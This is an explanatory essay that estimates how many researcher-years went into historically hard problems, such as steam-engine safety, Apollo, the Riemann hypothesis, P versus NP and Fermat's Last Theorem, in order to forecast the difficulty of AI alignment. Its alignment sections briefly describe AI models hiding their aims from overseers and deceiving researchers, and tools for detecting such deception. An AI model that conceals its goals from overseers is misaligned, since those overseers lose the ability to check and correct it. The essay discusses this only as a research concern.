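# Estimating the researcher-years spent on historically hard problems, and what they imply for AI alignment

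## What a researcher-year is and why forecasters count them

A researcher-year, or person-year, is one year of full-time work by one person on a problem. Forecasters use the unit to compare hard problems because how long a problem stayed open is a poor guide to how much work went into it. Inventors, scientists and inspectors needed about two centuries, from roughly 1700 to 1900, to make steam engines reasonably safe, but for most of that time hardly anyone was working on it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a March 2026 blog post, estimates that the safety work from 1700 to 1820 took 100 to 300 person-years, or between one and three people at a time. For NASA and its Apollo programme, it estimates 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years between 1958 and 1972, or more than 200,000 people at a time. That is at least ten thousand times as much work as the early steam safety effort, in about an eighth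 of the time.

Both figures are Fermi estimates, rough numbers made by multiplying a few guessed quantities. The post's author had Claude Opus, an AI model, put them together. The contrast would hold even if either figure were wrong by a factor of three.

### The terms

Official statistics already contain something close to a researcher-year. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that governments follow when they measure research, separates the headcount of research staff from their full-time equivalent (FTE). FTE is the hours a person actually spent on research divided by the hours people conventionally work in the same period, a definition that the World Bank's *Goal 9* page reproduces. A lecturer who splits the week equally between teaching and research counts as 0.5. An older OECD definition, in force until the end of 2015 and still available in Statistics Finland's *R&D in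 full-time equivalents (FTE)*, put a full year at about 35 hours a week with four to six weeks of holiday, or some 1,600 to 1,700 hours. It counted work outside normal hours only if someone paid for it. That rule suits a national survey of laboratories, but it would miss a mathematician who spends unpaid evenings on a conjecture.

Historical estimates are also looser than official ones about who counts as a researcher. The manual distinguishes researchers, who conceive or create new knowledge, from technicians and support staff, but people who estimate the effort behind a large project usually count everyone. For example, the steam-engine estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* includes boiler inspectors in its later decades, though few of them did research in the manual's sense. A "researcher-year" in such comparisons therefore often means a year of anyone's work towards the goal.

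Cumulative effort, written E(t), is the total number of researcher-years spent on a problem up to date t. If five people work for ten years and then twenty people work for five, the total is 150 researcher-years. Since few researchers give a whole career to one question, an estimator also needs the attention share, the fraction of a field's research time that goes to the problem. If a field has 2,000 full-time researchers and the attention share is one in a thousand, the problem receives two researcher-years per year.

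Three more terms come from forecasting. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a still-open problem gets solved. If two in every hundred open problems are solved in a typical year, h is 2%. A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before looking at the details of a case. Someone who knew only that h was 2% for famous conjectures would give any one of them about an 18% chance of being solved within ten years. The reference class is the set of past cases that supplies the prior, in this example the famous conjectures. People can reasonably disagree about which reference class to use. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that AI safety will resemble nuclear safety or air safety, where engineers add many layers of precautions, more than it resembles cryptography. A prior based on the history of aviation would be very different from one based on conjectures.

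### Alignment and its deadline

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty with a chess novice who struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Developers who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) divides the task into outer alignment, which is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, and inner alignment, which is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but worries about later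 ones.

Mathematicians lose little if a conjecture stays open for another century, but alignment researchers need to finish before developers build AI systems too capable for anyone to correct. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), one of the best-known pessimistic essays on the subject, does not call any of the difficulties it lists impossible for human science "if we had 100 years", but argues that developers will not have that long and must succeed on the first attempt that matters. Hubinger, who is much less pessimistic, also warns that time may run short. A common plan is to have AI systems do the hardest alignment research, but they might also need more time than a race between developers allows.

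The amount of work remaining on alignment also affects what governments and companies should do. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in current money, and argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding. Clear evidence that alignment was impossible, or close to it, would instead justify halting the development of superhuman AI.

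Forecasters rely more on the record of other hard problems partly because direct evidence from alignment research is thin and may be misleading. Anthropic noted in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Hubinger makes a similar point about the misaligned behaviour that researchers have found so far: it was easy to detect, often because the model wrote its reasoning down, so it is weak evidence about models that hide their aims better.

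### Olah's scale

The usual shorthand for how hard alignment might be comes from a diagram that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted on social media in 2023. It shows how different camps spread their expectations along a line with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Anthropic had already written in March 2023 that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Olah declined to give an official Anthropic distribution when asked, but said that views within the company averaged out to something like "a uniform prior over possibilities". A uniform prior over the five marks would give each a one-in-five chance.

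P versus NP, the fourth mark, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discussed the AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP≠VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI had released the day before. Specialists had regarded that conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP, as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Aaronson would not guess whether a proof of P≠NP was a day or a year away. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of that hypothesis, made with Claude, only three days before the VP≠VNP proofs. Olah chose P versus NP when it stood for a question that human mathematicians could not solve, and it may not serve that purpose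 much longer.

If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect, Hubinger would place alignment between trivial and steam engine on this scale, and expects the field to manage that. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out Apollo-level difficulty, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but allows that it could be close.

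Readers disagree about what the line measures. If it measured years, the marks would be in the wrong order, because steam-engine safety took about 200 years, rocketry took 69 from the first theory to the last Moon landing, and P versus NP is only 55 years old. One commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* assumed that it measures effort and suggested that the axis could be crudely relabeled in person-hours. Effort does rise from steam engines (tens of thousands of person-years) to Apollo (more than three million), but mathematicians have put only a few thousand person-years into P versus NP. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the source of these estimates, concludes that beyond Apollo the scale tracks how far a problem depends on a new way of thinking that a government cannot get by hiring more people.

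On that view the marks differ in kind, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a post of July 2023, develops the idea fully. It replaces Olah's marks, which it calls informal, with ten levels, each defined by the technique that would be enough to align AI. At level 2, training on human feedback is enough. At level 4 developers need AI help to supervise work that people cannot judge unaided, at level 6 they need tools that detect deception inside the model, and at level 9 they must replace deep learning, the technology behind all current leading systems, with something new. At level 10, alignment is impossible. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels without fixing the distances between them, though the post's author suspects large jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. A forecaster can use the scale to decide which methods to watch, but not to work out how long it would take to get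 from level 3 to level 6.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this modest difficulty could be fatal, because the developers of a superhuman system might get no second attempt. Steam engineers could learn from their failures. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors improved it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Some commenters replied that the "steam engine" label already implies room for retries, so a problem without them is harder by definition. This seems right as a reading of Olah, but it implies that a total of person-years is an incomplete measure of difficulty, since two problems can take the same amount of work but allow different numbers of mistakes.

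Effort is useful for forecasting because, unlike the kind of problem, it is a quantity. A forecaster can add up the work on alignment so far, project it forward as the field grows, and compare the result with the effort spent on other hard problems. Differences in kind between the problems still matter when estimating how much an extra researcher-year is worth.

### From years to a probability

Estimating the chance of solving a problem from how long it has been open takes five steps. This example uses invented numbers for a problem that has been open for 50 years in a field that now has 1,000 full-time researchers.

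1. Take the years open, which are 50.
2. Multiply by the size of the field. Had it always employed 1,000 people, it would have done 50,000 researcher-years of work. If it grew by 5% a year and reached 1,000 only now, the figure is about 18,000.
3. Multiply by the attention share. At 0.2%, the problem itself has received about 37 researcher-years.
4. Adjust for diminishing returns. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some of it is serial, meaning that one step must wait for another, so 100 people working for one year may achieve less than ten people working for ten.
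5. Convert the result into a probability, using a prior from a reference class of earlier problems and the amount of work that lies ahead.

With L(t) for the number of full-time researchers in the field at time t, g for its growth rate and s for a constant attention share, the second and third steps give the cumulative effort after T years as

E(T) = s × L(T) × (1 − e^(−gT)) / g.

Errors in these estimates multiply. If the field size could be off by a factor of two and the attention share by a factor of five, their product could be off by a factor of ten, even before adjusting for diminishing returns. The attention share is usually less certain, because statistical offices count researchers but nobody records how much time they spend on a particular conjecture.

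Estimating researcher-years is worth the work only if it changes the forecast. A time-based prior depends only on how long a problem has been open, while an effort-based prior depends on how much work has gone into it. If the invented field keeps growing at 5% a year, cumulative effort on the problem will double in the next 13 years, while the time it has been open will rise by only about a quarter, from 50 years to 63. If a doubling of either quantity brings a 20% chance of success, ignoring diminishing returns, the effort-based forecast for those 13 years is 20% and the time-based forecast is about 7%.

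A gap that size would matter a great deal for alignment, a young field where much of the work is recent. But the example gets that gap by assuming the same 20% chance for both kinds of doubling. A forecaster has to estimate each chance from past problems, and those problems were also in growing fields, so each time the years a problem had been open doubled, the work on it far more than doubled. Estimated from that history, the chance per doubling of effort would be lower than the chance per doubling of time, and the two forecasts would be closer together. Does counting effort still change the forecast once both priors have to fit the same record?

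## How long famous problems stayed open, and how field growth distorts the record

Mathematics has the best records of how long hard problems stay open, because mathematicians usually know who posed a conjecture and when somebody settled it. At least three groups have used those dates to make forecasts. Their lists don't include how many people worked on each problem, so growth in the number of mathematicians skews the results, and correcting for it takes some arithmetic.

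### Three lists of conjectures

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based the forecast on the distribution of times from formulation to proof for 18 solved mathematical problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, recount two objections. One reader commented that a sample of solved problems leaves out all the unsolved ones. Bolton, in the 2 February 2011 issue of *New Scientist*, argued that past times may be a poor guide because there are now far more mathematicians, with better tools.

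Hisano and Sornette then assembled a larger list that included open problems. They started from about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia and looked for the original source of each date. They could not date 16. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or refuted 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which gives an open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved in the coming year, whatever its age.

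Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, also used conjectures from Wikipedia. AI Impacts, the research group that published the work, collected them in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The analysis included the open conjectures by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial ends. The method calculates the share still open year by year. If 50 conjectures reached the age of 30 and mathematicians solved one of them in the following year, the estimated share still open falls by a fiftieth at that age. A conjecture that is 40 years old and still open counts at every step up to 40 and then drops out. The resulting curve closely followed an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100 in the headline finding.

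That half-life is easy to confuse with Hisano and Sornette's average wait, which is also 100 years. With a constant hazard h, the share of conjectures still open after t years is e^(−ht). The mean wait is 1/h, or 100 years when h is 0.01, but half of the conjectures are solved within ln 2 / h, or 69 years. The mean is longer because a few conjectures stay open for centuries. Bergal's half-life of 117 years corresponds to a hazard of about 0.6% a year and a mean wait of 169 years. The two lists therefore imply noticeably different chances that a new conjecture will be solved within 50 years, 39% at Hisano and Sornette's rate and 26% at Bergal's.

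Both lists depend on which conjectures people remember. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make solution times look too short, and that conjectures become notable partly by being hard, which would make them look too long. Hisano and Sornette think Wikipedia misses many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, since only those that withstood serious attempts become famous. Nobody has measured the net effect. The bias may not matter much when forecasting another famous problem, because that problem was selected the same way. It matters more for a research question that nobody has tested yet, whose true half-life is probably shorter than either list implies.

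### How growth shortens the recorded waits

Hisano and Sornette's main contribution is an argument about what happens to a list of waiting times when people pose more conjectures every year. Suppose the number of new conjectures grows at a rate a. A solved conjecture can show a wait of τ years only if somebody posed it at least τ years ago, when new conjectures were rarer by a factor of e^(−aτ). If f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times, a person who looks at the solved conjectures on the list sees

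P(τ) = C e^(−aτ) f(τ),

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In their data a is about 0.02, which means the number of new conjectures triples every 55 years. At that rate the list shows 100-year waits at about a seventh of their true frequency relative to very short ones, and 200-year waits at about a fiftieth.

Suppose the number of conjectures posed each year grows by 2% a year, and each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved in any given year. The true average wait for a solution is then 100 years, but the average among conjectures already solved is only 1/(0.02 + 0.01), or about 33 years. Anyone who works from solved problems alone, as Arbesman and Courtland did, would therefore expect solutions about three times too soon.

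The same reasoning provides a check on the hazard. With steady growth at rate a and a constant hazard h, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at h/a. Hisano and Sornette fitted their model to 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, apparently those left after they dropped every duration under 20 years. This gives h = 0.02 × 42/80, or 0.0105, which agrees with their figure. But if the hazard were constant, the cut should not change the ratio, and the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures gives 0.0143, a half-life of only 49 years. They seem to have dropped 18 solved conjectures and only four open ones. Either young conjectures are solved at a higher rate than old ones, or an open conjecture needs a couple of decades to become famous enough for Wikipedia.

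Hisano and Sornette tried three other distributions besides the exponential, found no significant difference in fit, and kept the exponential because it was the simplest. The choice affects the expected wait. The parameters they report imply a mean of 100 years for the exponential, 72 for the inverse Gaussian and 137 for the lognormal. The fitted Burr distribution has such a heavy tail that it has no finite mean.

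They worry more that the process is not stationary, meaning that the chance of solving a conjecture of a given age may depend on the date. The formula above corrects for growth in the number of conjectures but assumes that f(τ) stays the same, as if the number of mathematicians and their tools were fixed. They had no counts of mathematicians, so they used world population, which grew about 1.8% a year after 1750, and admitted that this probably understates growth in the number of mathematicians. They concluded that this kind of growth hides the true distribution, and that they could not reject a rate of 0.01 a year, though this does not establish that rate.

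### The forecasts for P versus NP

Despite these doubts, Hisano and Sornette offered a best guess of a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They say this combines the 0.01 rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a constant hazard of 1% a year yields a solution within the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, without any growth. A more serious error is that the calculation includes 41 years that had already passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard, the chance of a future solution doesn't depend on how long the problem has been open. For a problem still open in 2012, only the remaining 12 years count, so the chance was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

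Hisano and Sornette noted that 41% was close to Arbesman and Courtland's 50%, and took this as a sign that the earlier estimate was of the right order. After the correction, the two figures are far apart. If Arbesman and Courtland meant a 50% chance over the 14 years that remained in 2010, they assumed a hazard of about 5% a year, five times Hisano and Sornette's.

P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). By then, a public project had set more than a hundred AI agents to work on it (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The problem was still unsolved after 2024, but this is weak evidence against any of these forecasts, because a problem with a 50% chance of being solved by a given date will still be open on that date half the time.

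In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan (2019) compare two rules that disagree about what a problem's age implies, the constant hazard and the Doomsday argument. The Doomsday argument assumes that we encounter a problem at a random moment in its life, so a problem that is t years old has a 75% chance of lasting at least another t/3 years. This is equivalent to a Pareto prior on calendar time, under which the hazard falls as a problem ages. The two rules begin to conflict at an age of 87 years. At 100 years, the Doomsday rule gives a conjecture a 67% chance of lasting another 50, and a constant hazard of 0.01 gives it about 61%. Lipton and Regan report a much larger gap because they use a hazard of 0.02, but in Hisano and Sornette's graphs the 0.02 curve is the limit set by growth in the number of conjectures and does not directly measure how fast mathematicians solve them.

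Even the age of P versus NP is debatable. Most people count from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated it precisely, but Lipton and Regan note that the problem already appears in a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Those 15 years make no difference to a forecast that assumes a constant hazard, but under the Doomsday rule they raise the expected wait by more than a quarter.

People who use the Doomsday argument to predict humanity's future usually measure the past in human lives rather than years, because the population has grown so much. Lipton and Regan mention this adjustment but apply the rule to conjectures in years. The equivalent for a conjecture is to count researcher-years.

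### Years of work at present staffing

The earlier formula for cumulative effort comes from adding up a field's past staffing. With steady growth, a field that has L researchers today had L e^(−gu) of them u years ago. Without the attention share, the total over the t years since somebody posed the problem is

E = ∫₀ᵗ L e^(−gu) du = L (1 − e^(−gt)) / g.

Dividing by L turns the total into years of work at present staffing, which is how long today's field would need to repeat all the work it has done since the problem appeared. For an old problem in a fast-growing field, e^(−gt) is close to zero and the answer is close to 1/g, however old the problem is. The share of the work that falls in the last T years is

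(1 − e^(−gT)) / (1 − e^(−gt)).

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859, and it stayed open for 167 years, until a proof in November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer. The table shows what those 167 years amount to at different rates of field growth.

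| Growth rate g | Years of work at present staffing | Share done in the last 20 years | Share done in the last 50 years | Time taken by the latest half of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 167 | 12% | 30% | 84 years |
| 2% | 48 | 34% | 66% | 33 years |
| 3% | 33 | 45% | 78% | 23 years |
| 4.3% | 23 | 58% | 88% | 16 years |
| 6% | 17 | 70% | 95% | 12 years |

If the field has grown 2% a year, roughly the growth rate of world population, mathematicians since 1859 have done as much work as the field at its present size would do in 48 years. If it has grown 4.3% a year, a rate that comes from counts of mathematicians, they have done 23 years' worth, more than half of it in the last 20 years. These totals cover all of mathematics, but if the Riemann hypothesis has always received the same share of mathematicians' attention, the percentages in the table apply to it as well.

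### Counting mathematicians

The best counts of mathematicians come from *Mathematical Reviews*, an index of mathematical publications that goes back to 1940. In *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research*, Grossman (2002) used it to count how many people published in each decade. The growth rates in the last column follow from those counts.

| Decade | Publishing mathematicians | Growth per year since the previous decade |
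|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 10,000 | |
| 1950s | 24,000 | 8.8% |
| 1960s | 51,000 | 7.5% |
| 1970s | 97,000 | 6.4% |
| 1980s | 144,000 | 4.0% |
| 1990s | 192,000 | 2.9% |

World population is clearly a bad proxy for the number of mathematicians. If the two had grown together at 2% a year, the 192,000 mathematicians of the 1990s would imply about 71,000 in the 1940s, seven times as many as Grossman found. The index probably missed some people in the 1940s, because it was new and there was a war, but it is unlikely to have missed 60,000.

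Grossman puts the growth over the whole period at 6% a year. Brunson, Fassino and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network*, fitted an exponential curve to the same decades and got 4.3%. The figures differ because Grossman's depends only on the first and last decades, while the fitted curve uses every decade and is influenced most by the large recent counts. The 4.3% figure is better for adding up effort because it comes closest to the actual total. The six counts add up to 27 years of work at 1990s staffing, and steady growth at 4.3% would give 26 years, compared with 22 at 6% and 39 at 2%.

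Growth since the 1990s is harder to estimate. For 1985 to 2009, Brunson and colleagues estimate growth of 4.0% a year for researchers and 2.6% for publications, though they warn that neither curve fits well. According to *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014), the number of journal articles in the same index grew by about 3% a year between 2006 and 2012. Additions to the preprint server arXiv grew by about 13% a year between 2008 and 2012, presumably because mathematicians were posting more of their papers there. The growth of a single database can therefore be a misleading measure of the field's growth.

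The most recent estimate is lower. Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, drew 401 author profiles at random from the online version of the index and found that 64% of the authors had first published before 2005. Assuming a total of 334,000 in 2005, Agustín-Aquino estimates that there are 521,000 authors today, which implies growth of only 2.1% a year. But Grossman had already counted 337,000 authors by the end of the 1990s, and Brunson and colleagues found nearly 430,000 who published between 1985 and 2009 alone. The 2005 figure is therefore too low, and the estimate for today probably is too.

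All of these figures are headcounts, which exaggerate the growth in full-time work. In a 2023 column for the European Mathematical Society, Hulek and Teschke counted active authors in zbMATH Open, another index, and found that about 44% of authors have only one publication. Many of them published one paper from their doctoral thesis and left research, while others appear only as an additional coauthor. The number of active authors has grown much faster than the number of publications or the number of established mathematicians with long publication lists.

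Hulek and Teschke also found that the number of authors grew fastest in areas with large teams. Papers in optimisation and computer science now average more than four authors, compared with about 2.2 in the group of subjects that includes number theory. Most work on the Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, so the relevant growth rate for that problem in recent decades is probably closer to 3% than to 4%.

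### What happened before 1940

Grossman's counts begin 81 years after Riemann posed the hypothesis. For the earlier period, the available series cover science as a whole, and the most famous of them describes its growth. Derek de Solla Price, who founded the quantitative study of science, wrote in 1963 that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive (reproduced in Today in Science History). *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) gives the same range for the present.

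Price's claim follows from steady growth alone. If the number of people entering science grows at a steady rate g, and each lives for W years after entering, the share of all scientists in history who are still alive is 1 − e^(−gW). For someone who enters at 27 and dies at 80, W is 53, and Price's range of 80% to 90% corresponds to growth of between 3.0% and 4.3% a year. At 2% a year, the growth rate of world population, only about 65% would be alive.

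Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, tested the claim using the same two ages and counts of doctorates awarded in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. The number awarded each year had grown by 3.9% a year since 1961, doubling about every 18 years, and 90% of the people who had earned one since 1900 were still alive. Data for most of these countries went back only to 1999, and Gastfriend extended them in a straight line back to the first doctorates, so the early part of the series is partly guesswork. The American series stopped growing exponentially in 1971, and China accounted for much of the later growth.

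Publication data cover a longer period. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, grouped the references in modern papers by publication year and found that their number grew about 0.3% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, 3% until the late 1920s and 9% from then until about 2002. The 9% figure probably overstates the growth of research, since authors seldom cite old papers and much early work is missing from the data. *A Century of Science* (2017) counts authors instead and finds that their number grew 6.3% a year between 1900 and 2015, doubling every 11 years, with interruptions during both world wars.

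The number of papers could have grown because each scientist publishes more, which would make it a poor measure of effort. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), a follow-up to Bornmann and Mutz's work, finds growth in the number of researchers a more plausible explanation, citing an earlier study by Fanelli and Larivière. It also finds that growth rates differed between periods, so no single g describes the whole time since 1859.

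Estimating each period separately gives a better figure for the Riemann hypothesis than applying one growth rate throughout. From 1940 to 1999, mathematicians did the equivalent of 27 years of work at 1990s staffing. If their number grew by about 3% a year before 1940, the work from 1859 to 1939 adds a year and a half, because the field was so small. If the field has also grown by 3% a year since the 1990s, it is now about 2.6 times as large. At present staffing, the work before 2000 then comes to about 11 years and the work since 2000 to about 18, for a total of 29. The total would be 24 years if recent growth was 4% a year, or 36 if it was 2%.

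Almost all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the last few decades. Tripling the assumed number of mathematicians before 1940 would add only about a year to the total.

### What the correction does to comparisons

Old and young problems are much closer together when measured by effort instead of by years open. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years and P versus NP for 55, a ratio of three to one. If both fields grew by 3% a year, the work done on the two problems equals 33 and 27 years at present staffing. At 4.3% growth, it equals 23 and 21 years. This assumes that the two fields grew equally fast, but theoretical computer science, which barely existed in 1950, surely grew faster than number theory. Still, when two problems are both several decades old, most of the work on each is recent, so a longer history adds little to the total.

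It is less clear whether the extra mathematicians solved conjectures faster. If the hazard, the chance that an open conjecture is solved in a given year, were constant, the number of solutions should grow at the same rate as the number of conjectures. Hisano and Sornette found that after 1850 conjectures grew by 2% a year and solutions by 3.5%. A rising hazard would explain the difference, and we would expect one if more effort leads to faster solutions. Forgetting would also explain it, since a conjecture made in 1860 and proved in 1870 is now known as a theorem, and few people would put it on a list of conjectures. With only 60 solutions in the data, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

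Effort per conjecture grew more slowly than the field. If the number of mathematicians grew by 4.3% a year and the number of conjectures by 2%, the number of mathematicians per conjecture grew by only 2.3% a year, doubling every 30 years, while the field doubled every 16.

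## How much of a researcher's time goes to one problem

The share of researchers' attention that goes to a particular problem needs its own estimate. Dividing the number of mathematicians by the number of conjectures gives an average, but few conjectures are close to it, because some occupy dozens of specialists for decades while many have no one working on them.

A top-down estimate multiplies the number of people in the field by the fraction of their working time that goes to research and by the attention share, the fraction of that research time spent on the problem. Only the attention share lacks good data. A bottom-up estimate starts with evidence of work on the problem, such as papers or known specialists, and multiplies each item by the time it represents. This method doesn't require guessing about the whole field, but it misses work that left no trace.

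Bottom-up estimates of person-years can be too high if they multiply the final headcount of a growing group by the length of the period, because the average headcount can be far lower. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the number of boiler inspectors between 1855 and 1900 at 500 to 1,500. Over 45 years that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, yet the post gives 10,000 to 20,000. The lower figures make sense if the profession started small and averaged only 220 to 440 inspectors.

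### Starting from the whole field

The size of a field depends on who counts as a member. According to *Mathematics Turned Inside Out* (2011), American research universities have more mathematics faculty outside their mathematics departments than inside, and those outside do most of the mathematical research. Counting only the departments would cut the field by more than half. For a problem in number theory, the smaller count is probably better, since an engineer or economist who develops new mathematics is unlikely to be working in that area.

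Allgood and Walstad's *How Economists Allocate Time to Teaching and Research* uses survey data from 2003–04 on 1,000 professors in six disciplines at American research and doctoral universities. The mathematicians worked 51.4 hours a week, with 31.1 spent on teaching and 12.0 on research, the fewest research hours of the six disciplines.

A later survey gives a higher figure. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, wrote to professors at the 158 American institutions with the most research funding. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) uses about 4,200 of the responses, from all fields, and reports a 50-hour week, with 39% of the time (19 or 20 hours) spent on research and another 9% on raising money. But only 3.3% of the people contacted completed the survey, and the sample leaves out professors who do no research. Respondents also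 reported how they expected to spend the next five years, and people tend to be optimistic about such things. Professors at Boise State University who logged their own time for Ziker's *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* spent 30% of it on administrative tasks.

Students and postdocs spend a larger share of their time on research than professors do. In physics, *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) puts research at 70–90% of working time for students and postdocs, compared with 30–60% for senior professors. A field with equal numbers of junior researchers at 80% and professors at 30% would average 55%.

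The OECD measures full-time equivalents against a conventional week. The mathematicians' 12 hours therefore count as 30% of a 40-hour week, or 34% of the 35-hour week in the older definition, although they are only 23% of the hours the mathematicians worked. With a 40-hour week, the two surveys give 0.3 and 0.5 researcher-years per professor per year.

Averages may also understate the research time of people who take on famous problems. In Allgood and Walstad's data, mathematicians in the top 100 departments taught 1.7 classes, compared with 2.9 elsewhere. Their regression for all six disciplines implies that a professor with twice as many classes does about 40% less research. These corrections change the result by a factor of about two, while the share of research that goes to one problem can vary by a factor of a thousand.

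### How many people have tried

The closest thing to data on that share comes from the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and their answers for the first 14 problems ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and mathematicians warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

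One problem in the collection asks for a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. In *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI's staff estimated that about 100 people knew the problem well, that 5 to 10 had made a serious attempt, and that an expert would need 3 to 12 months. So perhaps one in ten or twenty of those who knew the problem well had seriously tried to solve it. Assuming that every specialist was working on it would make an estimate of the research time far too high.

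Multiplying the attempts by the months is an unreliable way to estimate the time spent, which would come to between 1.25 and 10 researcher-years, because it assumes that each person worked long enough for a 50% chance of success. If five people had done so, and their chances were independent, all five would have failed only one time in 32, and ten people only about one time in a thousand. The real attempts were probably shorter or made by less suitable people, or the problem was harder than the staff thought. Huang and colleagues solved the problem in August 2026, working with AI, according to the update log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

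A problem's presence on a list is weak evidence of how much work people have put into it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that many of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy after a modest effort by people or AI, while others became central to subfields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked out 68 that seemed both important and difficult, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Dividing the total effort evenly across the list would greatly overestimate the work done on most of the problems and underestimate the work done on the famous ones.

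Even a problem that professionals have failed to solve may have received very little work. Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture in 2019 that they could not prove then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI eventually solved it. Although the conjecture had been open for years, the only known earlier work on it was Brian and Larson's own attempts.

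### An estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. In *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Corry (2007) reviewed the historical record and found only three people who gave the problem a substantial part of their working lives: Sophie Germain in the early nineteenth century, Harry Vandiver in the twentieth, and Wiles. Popular accounts, by contrast, describe more than three centuries of struggle.

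Other mathematicians spent much less time on Fermat's Last Theorem. Leonhard Euler had been writing to Christian Goldbach for 24 years before the theorem came up, in the last half page of a letter. Ernst Kummer proved it for every exponent below 100, but published two fairly short articles on it alongside a long series on higher reciprocity, which he considered the central problem of number theory. In the next generation, Dmitry Mirimanoff and Arthur Wieferich made the most significant contributions. About 12 of Mirimanoff's 60 articles and one of Wieferich's nine deal with matters related to the theorem, so even the leading contributors of that period apparently gave it between a tenth and a fifth of their output.

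The best count of papers is in Leonard Dickson's history of number theory (1919–1923), which lists about 240 items on Fermat's Last Theorem published after Kummer's work. Corry points out that most are one to three pages long and that many of their authors were not thinking about Fermat. The theorem takes up 45 of the book's roughly 800 pages, or nearly 6%. This is a poor estimate of the share of attention it received, because Dickson was saving quadratic reciprocity, a much larger subject, for a fourth volume that never appeared.

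A bottom-up estimate can treat the three dedicated people separately and count everyone else by their papers:

E = N × t × u + G + V + W.

N is the number of papers by other mathematicians, t is the researcher-years spent on each paper, and u is a multiplier for unpublished work. G and V are the researcher-years spent by Germain and Vandiver, and W is the total for Wiles and his collaborator Richard Taylor together.

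The low value of N is half of Dickson's items plus 100 later papers, and the high value is all of his items plus 500 later papers. The counts of later papers are guesses, since Dickson's list stops around 1919. The low value of t is two weeks, which suits a one-page note. The high value is 0.3 years, the research time per paper of a mathematician who spends 12 hours a week on research and publishes once a year. A multiplier of 1 means there was no unpublished work, and 5 means there were four hours of unpublished work for every hour behind a paper.

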